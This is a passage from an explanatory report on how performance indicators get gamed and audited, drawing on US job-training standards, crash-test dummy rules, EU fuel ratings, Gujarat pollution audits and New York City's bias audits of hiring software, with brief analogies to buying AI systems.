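Heckman and colleagues conclude that popular discussion has overstated the problem. They are probably right about this programme, but it had safeguards that another might lack. The department lowered the standard for centres that took more welfare recipients, and by 1988 nine of the 16 states in the experiment paid centres for enrolling groups that were hard to place. The data also cover only applicants who reached the experiment's lottery. At the site in Corpus Christi, Texas, only about a third of applicants did, so the data would miss any harm to people staff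 had already turned away.

### Did the placement figures predict the benefit of training?

The National JTPA Study covered 16 centres and about 20,000 people in the late 1980s. A lottery gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and barred the rest for 18 months. Because chance decided who got in, the difference between the two groups' later earnings measures the programme's effect. Many centres refused to take part, so the 16 were not a random sample, but on average they were much like the others.

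Even an experiment can't measure how much one person gained, because nobody can both take the training and go without it. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted people into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group they calculated the average gain from training and the average value of each indicator. If the indicators predicted gains well, the groups with the best figures would also have gained the most. The table shows how the gain in earnings over 18 months changed as each indicator rose, and how much of the variation in gains between groups it explained.

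| Rise in the indicator | Women: change in gain | Women: variation explained | Men: change in gain | Men: variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, $1 | −$578 | 8.1% | +$465 | 3.3% |
| Employment at exit, 10 points | −$12 | 0.04% | +$254 | 7.8% |
| Weekly earnings three months after exit, $10 | −$37 | 0.4% | +$67 | 2.0% |
| Employment three months after exit, 10 points | +$151 | 2.5% | +$258 | 2.6% |

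None of these eight relationships is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Across all the comparisons, including those for employment and for 30 months, the closest fit explained only 12% of the variation, and it was in the wrong direction, since groups of women with higher wages at exit gained less employment from the training. Employment at exit was a somewhat better predictor for men, but over 30 months it explained only 1% of the variation in their earnings gains.

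The experiment measured each group's gain imprecisely, so even a good indicator would have appeared to fit poorly, and the results don't prove that the indicators were worthless. But a department that pays for high placement figures needs some evidence that they go with larger benefits, and the experiment provided almost none. Of six other studies that made similar comparisons, four reached similar conclusions. One of them covered Job Corps, a federal programme for young people, and found that highly ranked centres did not systematically help their trainees more than low-ranked ones.

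The most favourable study covered a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. In that programme, short-term employment and earnings did predict gains in earnings. The trainees were similar, they all learned the same job, and probably few went on to further training that would have changed their later prospects. A placement figure may be a reasonable guide under those conditions, but JTPA offered many kinds of training to very different people.

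### How the department revised its indicators

Courty and Marschke describe the programme's history as a cycle in which the department sets an indicator, managers learn to game it, the department finds out and changes it, and managers adapt again. The 90-day rule was one such change. It probably made the figures more accurate, even though centres learned to exploit the window.

By the late 1980s, investigators worried that centres relied on quick job-search help that did nothing for trainees' skills. The department began to measure employment and earnings 13 weeks after exit, and in the early 1990s it dropped the measures taken at exit. Centres then had less to gain from manipulating exit dates, because they had less control over whether someone would have a job three months later.

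Managers then focused on the 13th week. Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres from the experiment, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said that staff now kept track of trainees until the follow-up date. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All of the administrators said that contact stopped after that. Some of this help may have had lasting benefits, since a person who keeps a job for three months may well keep it longer. But the cut-off suggests that the centres cared more about the follow-up date than about trainees' prospects.

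Research by Marschke, summarised in the book by Heckman and colleagues, suggests that the later measurement date helped by encouraging centres to offer more of the intensive training that raises long-term earnings. Employment at 13 weeks was a poor guide to which groups gained most, but an indicator that reveals little about individual trainees can still lead a centre to offer better courses.

The department also stopped using cost per placement as a measure in 1990, because officials believed that it discouraged longer courses. Vendors of expensive classroom training had lobbied for the change. Centres then offered more vocational classes, but these raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training, and the average benefit of training fell. The measure had apparently steered centres away from a poor use of money, although it may also have led them to cut corners within courses.

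The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA in 2000, moved the follow-up to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. This comparison could overstate the benefit of training, because people's earnings tend to dip just before they enrol and would partly recover even if the training were useless. The department later abandoned it. The department had also replaced its statistical adjustment of standards with negotiated targets, but by 2009 it was testing statistical models again. It is unclear whether the new system reduced selection. In 2002, Congress's audit office still thought that the need to meet targets might be the main factor in whom centres served.

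Goodhart's law seems to have applied here too. In a later study, Courty and Marschke found some evidence that the follow-up measures were less closely related to the programme's true goal after awards depended on them than before. They argue that a principal can't choose an indicator by its past record alone, and has to try it out and observe the results.

They also propose checking on trainees at a random date within a long window, a revision the department had not tried. Centres could not prepare for a particular day and would have to spread their help across the whole period. A buyer of AI could likewise test a system on dates the provider doesn't know in advance.

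### The case for performance standards

The standards look better than the alternatives. Before JTPA, the federal government relied on detailed rules about how local agencies should operate, which could show that an agency had followed procedure but not that anyone was better off. Barnow and Smith consider two other options, a fixed-price contract, which would leave agencies free to pursue their own aims within the rules, and reimbursement of costs, which would encourage them to overspend, as it has in health care. Measuring the true benefit every year was impractical, because the experiment at only 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

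The department could have kept the indicators without attaching money to them. A 1993 federal law requires agencies to measure their performance but offers no financial rewards, and some observers think it has changed management less than its supporters expected. Removing the money would not have ended gaming either, since centres were already hiding their failures before any money was at stake.

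The benefits of the standards are harder to identify. The standards clearly got local managers' attention, and they may have made staff work harder or organise training better. The experiment could not detect this, because every centre in it was already working under the standards. If the standards had led every centre to add $100 to each trainee's earnings, the relation between the indicators and the gains would have looked the same.

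Heckman and colleagues know of evidence on this point from only one comparable programme, a trial of team bonuses in Britain's public employment service. Small teams became more productive but large ones did not, and the bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs with little effect on measures of quality.

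## Car makers that designed for the crash-test dummy

A safety rule for American cars lets researchers compare work done with and without a standard, which was not possible in the job-training experiment. Car makers could redesign only some of their models at once, so for years cars from before and after the rule were on the road at the same time. The rule also required the same size of dummy for every car, so researchers could check whether people of other sizes gained as much as people of that size.

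The principal was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and the car makers were the providers. *An Evaluation of Side Impact Protection* (Kahane, 2007) describes how NHTSA amended its side-impact standard in 1990 and phased in a new crash test over the 1994 to 1997 model years. In the test, a moving barrier hits the side of the car at 33.5 mph. Sensors on the ribs and lower spine of a dummy next to the impact record its chest acceleration, and a formula turns the readings into an injury score. The law allowed a score of up to 90 in two-door cars and 85 in four-door cars. NHTSA also published star ratings from a higher-speed version of the test, which gave car makers a reason to do better than the law required.

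The dummy was 5 feet 8 inches tall and weighed about 169 pounds, like an average American man of the 1960s. The government saved money by building it from parts of an older dummy for frontal crashes (Wu 2022, *Essays on the Role of Metrics in Innovation*). By 1994 almost half of licensed drivers were women, and the average man was about 13 pounds heavier. The test did not measure how well a car protected people of other sizes, or how well it protected anyone's head. Kahane found that in the type of crash the test simulated, about a quarter of front-seat occupants with life-threatening injuries had such injuries only in the head or neck.

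### Who gained from the rule

*Measurement for Dummies?* (Wu, 2025) examines whether the rule mainly benefited people built like the dummy. The study covers more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*, a summary from Wu's university. Deaths in side impacts fell by 44% after the rule. The risk of death fell by about 72% for occupants close to the dummy's height and weight, and by about 41% for everyone else.

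Wu's thesis, an earlier version with about 22,700 observations, describes the method in detail. A car model usually goes four or five years between major redesigns, so when the rule arrived, some models were due for one and others had just had one. Wu compared the risk of death in models redesigned since the rule with the risk in models not yet redesigned, adjusting for differences between models, years, crashes and occupants. Wu then tested whether the risk fell more for people within half a standard deviation (roughly 5 cm and 9 kg) of the dummy's height and weight.

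Several checks support the result. The redesigns made no significant difference to deaths in frontal and rear crashes, so general improvements in the cars or more careful drivers are unlikely to explain it. The extra benefit for dummy-sized occupants held under wider and narrower definitions of that group, and among both men and women.

However, the thesis reports that the risk for dummy-sized occupants fell by about 7 percentage points, when the average risk in the whole sample was only 3.6%. These occupants must have started with at least about twice the average risk, which is hard to explain for people of middling size. If chance explains part of that high starting risk, it also explains part of the later fall. The published gap between 72% and 41% may be too wide for the same reason.

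Kahane's evaluation of NHTSA's rule, which the agency itself published, is a separate check on the rule's overall benefit. The table shows average injury scores for front-seat dummies (lower is better).

| Cars | Two-door | Four-door |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | 90 | 85 |
| 1981–1985 models | 114 | 85 |
| 1993–1996 models not yet certified under the rule | 95 | 71 |
| Certified models without side air bags | 69 | 63 |
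| Certified models with side air bags | 44 | 48 |

Car makers did much better than the minimum needed to pass. This may be partly because they could advertise a better star rating, whereas the job-training centres often earned nothing for exceeding their standards.

Kahane estimates that stronger structures and padding, without air bags, cut the risk of death by 33% in two-door cars (uncertainty range 18% to 47%) and 17% in four-door cars (7% to 27%), compared with models from the early 1980s. These figures apply to front-seat occupants on the struck side in crashes with other vehicles. The changes saved an estimated 803 lives in 2003.

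That is well below Wu's 44%, and side air bags probably account for some of the gap. Car makers began fitting them in 1996, and nearly 30% of new cars had chest bags by the 2003 model year. Kahane treats air bags separately and credits chest and head bags together with a further 24% reduction. Wu's method counts any improvement that arrived with a redesign, and the check against frontal and rear crashes would miss a device that works mainly in side impacts. But it would be wrong to subtract the air bags entirely, because some car makers may have fitted them to improve their score on NHTSA's test, even though NHTSA didn't require them.

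On either estimate, designing for a narrow indicator saved many lives, including those of people the indicator did not represent. The theory predicts this when measured and unmeasured tasks complement each other. A stronger door frame slows an incoming car regardless of who is sitting behind it. Padding may protect people less evenly, since its benefit depends on where it meets the body.

### Why the same test produced different cars

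The averages hide a large difference between firms. In the published study, car makers with both a record of taking safety seriously and skill in measurement cut deaths by about 54% across occupants of all sizes. Those with neither cut deaths by about 63% among dummy-sized occupants but had no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. These firms had neglected the people the test left out, though they had not cheated.

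UCLA Anderson Review describes how Wu measured the two traits:

- For commitment to safety, Wu looked at what a firm did when it learned of a safety problem in one of its models. Some firms acted before the government ordered a recall, and others waited for the order.
- For measurement skill, Wu went through nearly 4,000 car-related patents from before 1994 and counted how often they cited scientific research on measurement and testing.

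It makes sense that a firm would need both. Even if it cares about safety, it won't know whom it is failing to protect unless it can test its designs on different bodies. And a firm that can run such tests may not bother if the law doesn't require them. Measurement skill also affected what the firms built. Firms without a testing culture mostly relied on steel reinforcement and thicker padding, which added about 39 pounds to a car and lowered its fuel economy by roughly one mile per gallon. Firms with more expertise could show that lighter, more advanced materials were worth their price, and largely avoided the added weight and lost fuel economy.

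The evidence for the split among firms is weaker than the evidence that the rule saved lives. Safety records and measurement skill were not randomly assigned, so firms that had them may also have had richer customers, better engineers or more money for research. Wu can show that these firms protected a wider range of people, but not that giving a careless firm a testing laboratory would lead it to do the same.

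"No statistically significant improvement" can mean that the benefit was zero or that the data were too thin to detect it. The thesis used four other measures of a firm's interest in safety: safety language in its annual reports, safety language in press coverage of its new models, its safety patents, and the share of its models that had faced a defect investigation. On each measure, the better half of firms reduced the risk for people unlike the dummy by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and the other half reduced it by 0.8 to 1.1 points. The smaller reductions are not significantly different from zero, but a rough calculation from the thesis's standard errors suggests that none of the four gaps between better and worse firms is significant at the 5% level either.

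The evidence that a firm needs both traits is even weaker. In the thesis, which sorts firms by annual reports and patents together, the risk for people unlike the dummy fell by 2.0 points at firms that scored well on both and by 0.5 points at firms that scored well on neither. It fell by 2.1 or 2.6 points at firms that scored well on only one, though these estimates are imprecise. The published study uses different measures and concludes that only firms with both traits made broad improvements. Together, the two versions are fair evidence that firms with neither trait did worst, but they leave it uncertain whether one trait is enough.

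Even so, the pattern doesn't fit the simplest model of incentive pay, in which car makers facing the same test would all divide their effort the same way. Versions that allow for unpaid effort and differing costs fit better.

A principal's choice of provider may therefore matter as much as its choice of indicator. The agency that buys a benefits system could ask each bidder how it handled past faults that customers had not yet complained about, and what tests it runs beyond those its contracts require. Goodhart's law applies to the answers too, since a developer that knew the questions in advance could prepare a flattering record.

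### Adding more dummies

The obvious remedy is to test with dummies of more than one size. NHTSA did so in 2007, when it upgraded the side-impact standard to cover head injuries as well, and it treated a dummy the size of a small woman as an integral part of the change (NHTSA, 2007). The agency predicted that the new requirements would save over 300 lives a year, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine. That estimate covers all the requirements together, so it can't show much about the extra dummy's contribution.

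A dummy modelled on a small woman still leaves out many women, and a scaled-down male dummy represents no woman well. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested dummies of an average woman and an average man in two car seats that had protected men and women unequally in real crashes. At 16 km/h, the two dummies moved so differently that results from one could not substitute for results from the other. The study covers only two seats, but it links the laboratory results to injuries on the road, which is the check a new indicator most needs.

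Progress has been slow. In November 2025, the US government announced a more lifelike female dummy and said it would consider using it in its crash tests (McMurray and McAvoy, Associated Press, 2025). A later NHTSA study found that women had a significantly higher risk than men in 26% of 150 statistical models of crash injury.

Adding more dummies to crash tests would help most with firms that design only for the test. UCLA Anderson Review also suggests that regulators help firms develop their own measurement skills, which might protect people whom no dummy represents, but nobody has yet tested whether this works.

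### When a misleading fuel rating leaves buyers better off

Car makers have also responded to official fuel consumption tests, and some went beyond neglect. In the European Union, a laboratory test gives each model a rating for carbon emissions, which depend directly on the fuel it burns. Regulators use the rating to enforce emission limits, and buyers use it to estimate their fuel bills. A car maker can lower the rating with a more efficient engine. It can also game the test, in the narrow sense, by preparing the test car in ways that make no difference on the road.

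Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured gaming by comparing official ratings with on-road fuel use from Dutch drivers' fuel-card records. Few people drive the way the laboratory test prescribes, so a gap between the two does not by itself prove gaming. But the gap grew far too quickly for driving habits, which change slowly, to explain it.

They conclude that this gaming probably left car buyers better off. In an example with invented figures, a car maker can meet the emission limit honestly with technology that costs €800 per car and saves the owner €500 in fuel. If the technology saved more than it cost, the firm could have sold it without any rule. Gaming the test costs only €100 but saves no fuel. If competition forces the firm to pass on the whole difference, gaming makes the car €700 cheaper and adds €500 in fuel costs, leaving the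 buyer €200 better off.

The false rating also harms some buyers by leading them to choose the wrong car, but most would have chosen the same model anyway. If one in ten ends up with a car worth €250 less to them, the average loss is €25 per buyer, and buyers still gain €175 each on average. They break even if the firm passes on three quarters of its saving.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the car market, the benefit from lower prices substantially outweighs the harm from bad information over a wide range of assumptions. Their summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, puts the harm from mistaken choices at about a tenth of the price effect in many cases. These are model results, not observations of what buyers would have paid if every firm had been honest. They also depend on a strict rule, because without one a firm that fakes its rating avoids no expensive technology, so it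 has no saving to pass on and buyers get only the misleading figure.

The argument covers only buyers, but the rule existed mainly to protect other people. In the example, burning the extra €500 of fuel harms everyone affected by climate change, and if that harm exceeds €175 per car, gaming makes society worse off. Gaming also hurts honest car makers. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that an emissions policy roughly triples what a single firm can gain by gaming when all its rivals are honest, which also increases the pressure on those rivals to game.

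A purchaser of AI can be in the same position as the car buyer. If a developer inflates its accuracy score and shares the savings through a lower fee, the benefits agency might save money, while the system harms claimants whose unusual cases it gets wrong.

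## Pollution audits in Gujarat, where the auditor's incentives were changed

A well-chosen indicator still fails if the person who records it earns more by misreporting it. If an auditor passes a factory regardless of its emissions, the result no longer depends on the factory's effort, so even a heavy penalty for failing gives the factory no reason to clean up.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had this problem in the 2000s. The principal is its Pollution Control Board, and the providers are the roughly 20,000 plants it regulates. The indicators are concentrations of pollutants in a plant's smoke and wastewater. They don't measure the total amount a plant emits, but they are close to what the board cares about, and trained staff can measure them with standard equipment.

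### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

In 1995, farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering audits of highly polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which later helped fund the research. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, take samples and report the results to the state pollution control board.

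*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the court had added. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so plants needed a report, but it didn't have to be true.

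Prices suggest that many audits were not done properly. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out. An honest auditor would have had to charge more for a report that the client liked less. The board thought the audits too unreliable to use, and factory owners went to court to abolish them, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

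### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on 473 small and medium plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
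- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

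The accuracy score averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks. In the published formula, errors in opposite directions appear to cancel out, so an auditor could have offset understating one pollutant by overstating another. A principal that copies the scheme should count the size of each error regardless of direction.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results affected nobody's pay and never reached the board. The researchers could therefore see how auditors reported when they expected no check.

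### How the back-checks exposed false readings

A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor and a back-checker proves little. But this variation should push some readings up and others down. Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and only 7% above the limit. The back-checks put 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

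Auditors most likely invented the readings that bunched just below the limit, choosing figures that would pass without attracting attention. They seem to have done this even for some very clean plants, perhaps because it cost less than measuring. Real readings might also bunch there if plants spent only as much on cleaning as the law required, or if the regulator set the limit where most plants could just meet it, but then the back-checks would have bunched there too. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so plants could have run more cleanly on the day. That might account for some of the low readings, but hardly for so many in such a narrow band.

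The table covers all the pollutants. Each figure, in percentage points, is the share of auditors' readings in a category minus the share of back-checks in that category. Accurate auditing would give figures near zero.

| Excess in auditors' readings | All pollutants | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, old system | 28.8 | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| Within the limit, reformed system | 5.4 | 10.7 | −3.4 |
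| Just below the limit, old system | 27.0 | 29.7 | 23.0 |
| Just below the limit, reformed system | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. False reports disappeared for air pollutants (the estimate is slightly negative, probably because of noise), but more than a third remained for water pollutants. Auditors still favoured figures just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Over the whole experiment, a given firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system. So the reform changed how the same firms behaved, and didn't work only by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Among car makers, by contrast, a firm's own habits had mattered a great deal.

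### Less water pollution, but little change in the air

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Because pollutants are measured in different units, they converted each reading to standard deviations, which show how much readings for that pollutant usually vary. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction.

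The size of this effect depends partly on a few plants that had extremely high readings under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it, to 0.11. However, Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before.

Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance, even though reporting had improved more for air than for water. Accurate reports reduce pollution only if the principal acts on them, and water had been the board's priority since the farmers' lawsuit.

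The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the way the board punished violations, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear even if its auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where emissions were over ten times the limit.

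The researchers also tested a more conventional remedy, more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to their funder, describes how they roughly doubled inspections at a random half of the plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated drop was about 0.1 standard deviations, an estimate too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

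By a tentative estimate, the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. Those figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and leave out some of what plants spent to reduce it.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show the effect of each part of the reform, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test the parts separately.

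When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group, after falling through the first year, but did not jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more truthful, but their start date wasn't set by lottery, so something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also indicates that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants.

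Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If the board only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money or hand it back to their clients. Random assignment alone would leave the fee too low to pay for real measurements. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more business. Higher profits don't explain the auditors' honesty either, because fees rose by about 21,000 rupees per plant, while doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 more than they had been spending.

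Gujarat has since tried something close to the package without back-checks. In 2015 the board began to assign auditors at random and fix their fees, but 3ie found that by 2019 it still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks. Board officials read through the reports instead. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 review of air pollution in Gujarat, examines 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It records that air readings in the audits did not match the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. This is weak evidence that random assignment and fixed fees are not enough, because the chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches and many of these plants were much larger than those in the experiment. But it does show that unreliable figures could still get through.

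India's national audit rules of 2025 bar auditors from having financial ties to the plants they audit, but a plant can still hire its own auditor to check its compliance. The rules leave auditors' payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

### When a false report stops paying

Back-checks deter an auditor only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from a false report. Suppose the principal re-measures a fraction *p* of reports, a false report costs the auditor *L* if the back-check exposes it, and falsifying brings a gain of *G*. Falsifying does not pay once

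*pL* > *G*.

With back-checks on one report in five, *L* has to be more than five times *G*. If an auditor in Gujarat saved 26,000 rupees by skipping the work at one plant, the loss would have to exceed 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the flat fee. If the plant also paid a bribe of 20,000, the loss would have to exceed 230,000. The principal can use a smaller penalty if it checks more often. With back-checks on one report in two and no bribe, the loss would only have to exceed 52,000 rupees.

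The condition is harder to meet when an auditor falsifies many reports, because the board can strike off an auditor only once. An auditor who falsifies ten reports saves 260,000 rupees and has an 89% chance that the board re-measures at least one. To deter this, losing the licence must cost more than 291,000 rupees, over twice the amount that deters a single false report. The accuracy bonuses alone were too small a deterrent, because falling from the top pay band to the bottom would have cost an auditor with ten plants 175,000 rupees, less than the 260,000 saved. If these estimates are about right, auditors who did the work must also have feared for their future business, or cared about doing it properly.

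The calculation so far assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report and never condemns an honest one. If it flags a false report with probability *q* and an honest one with probability *h*, honest auditors also face some risk of the penalty. What deters falsification is only the extra risk, so the condition becomes

*p*(*q* − *h*)*L* > *G*.

If back-checks flag 80% of false reports and 10% of honest ones, the loss needed to deter one false report rises from 130,000 rupees to about 186,000. If they flag both at the same rate, no penalty will deter false reports.

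The second measurement therefore has to be precise enough for the principal to tell a false report from an honest error. It should measure the same quantity under the same conditions, before that quantity has had time to change. The auditor must not know in advance which reports the principal will re-measure, and the back-checker must have nothing to gain from confirming the first result. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

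### Re-measuring the quality of an AI system

Some indicators of an AI system meet these requirements better than pollution does. The benefits agency could have an outside auditor report the system's accuracy on its 2,000 test claims, then pay someone else to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. The two results should be almost identical if they cover the same claims and the same version of the system. The agency has to keep a copy of that version, or the developer or auditor could blame any difference on an update.

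Explanations are harder to check because honest panels of officials can disagree about them, so a back-check would flag many honest ratings and miss some false ones. The developer's honesty about faults is even harder to check, because the agency has no list of undisclosed faults to sample from.

Carbon offsets show how auditing works when nobody can measure the true value. A forest protection project earns credits for the emissions it prevented, which depend on how much of the forest people would otherwise have cut down. The project's developer chooses and pays the auditor. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects that had significantly overstated their benefits. Of the still-active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry of such projects, 64% had validated at least one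 of the 95. This shows that the failures were not confined to a few firms, but the 64% is not an error rate. Verra fairly objects, in *Beyond the Headlines*, that the study selected these projects, out of 2,485 on its register, because they had overstated their credits. An auditor with many clients is also more likely to have approved at least one bad project.

In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025), Giles argues that auditors may interpret evidence in their clients' favour without consciously deciding to. A back-check can't settle such a case because it only adds a second opinion. The principal then has to rely more on who selects and pays the auditor, which several payment models proposed for AI auditors also address. The Gujarat experiment supports changing both selection and payment, but only for auditors who knew that someone might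 measure the same chimney again.

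## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use software to score or screen job applicants have had to publish a yearly audit of it. As under Gujarat's old system, the audited side chooses and pays the outside auditor. The indicator is also much weaker than Gujarat's. A pollution reading is close to what the regulator cares about, but a hiring tool can treat groups very unequally and still get a perfect figure from an honest auditor.

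New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The city is the principal, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The providers are mostly software vendors, because most employers lease their tools. But the law puts every duty on the employer, since the city can regulate employers within its borders but not a developer based elsewhere. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that a vendor can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit. The employer is then responsible to the city for software it can't inspect.

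An employer that uses automated hiring software in New York City must have a bias audit of it that is less than a year old, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The figures an audit must contain

If a tool decides who moves on to the next stage, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move on. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the sample's median. A group's *impact ratio* is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

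Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins in *New York City Releases New Guidance on Law*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's results, though they can still be liable under other discrimination laws. An employer may therefore publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, but a rejected applicant could use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit.

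### How a ratio of 1.0 can hide a large gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and both groups average 50 points on the tool's scale. Men's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 8 for women. The table shows how many men and women get an interview at different cut-offs, assuming scores follow a bell curve and rounding to whole people.

| Interviews go to | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
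|---|---|---|---|
| Top 180 | 86 | 94 | 0.91 (men) |
| Top 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Top 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 (women) |
| Top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 (women) |

For a scoring tool, the law requires only the ratio in the second row. An employer that interviews 20 people can therefore publish a ratio of 1.0, even though the ratio that matters to its applicants is 0.43. In the top row, the tool rejects 14 men and only 6 women, but the four-fifths rule wouldn't flag this because a ratio of selection rates stays close to 1 when nearly everybody passes.

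A vendor could exploit this by adjusting scores near the middle until the groups' scoring rates match, without changing the top of the ranking. An auditor could not detect this from the scoring rates alone.

The median can lead to the same verdict as a company's real cut-off. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, with data on 77,460 candidates. The company used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. They checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of these, the median and the real cut-off led to the same verdict under the four-fifths rule. Of the other four, one failed the rule only when the median was used, and three failed only when the real cut-off was used.

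One of those three was trivial, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.79. The other two were more serious. Both concerned candidates of two or more races, whose ratio fell from 0.85 at the median to 0.75 at the real cut-off in one model, and from 0.88 to 0.78 in the other. This company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, so an employer that interviews only the top few percent might see larger differences.

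The choice of cut-off score can also reverse the direction of a gap. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a test in which a language model rated applicants. White applicants passed less often than others at a cut-off of 5, more often at 4, and at almost the same rate at 3. According to the study, such gaps may come from a biased model or from real differences between the groups of applicants, and the ratio doesn't show which.

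### What no ratio records

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool can predict who will do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. Predictive ability also matters legally, because federal guidelines require an employer whose procedure has a low ratio to show that the procedure is related to the job.

Audits under Local Law 144 cover only sex and race or ethnicity, not disability, age or pregnancy. Software that automatically screens out older applicants could therefore get a perfect result. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned software that did this.

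An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, even within the categories the law covers. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, for example, are about 0.04% of the city's population.

The audits also don't cover the hiring decision itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole process around it. Managers who interview the tool's chosen candidates may add bias or correct it. Newer tools can treat people unequally before producing a score. Current audits don't examine whether a hiring agent requests extra evidence about candidates from some groups more than others, but *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a check for this.

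### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering the tools of 22 vendors. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

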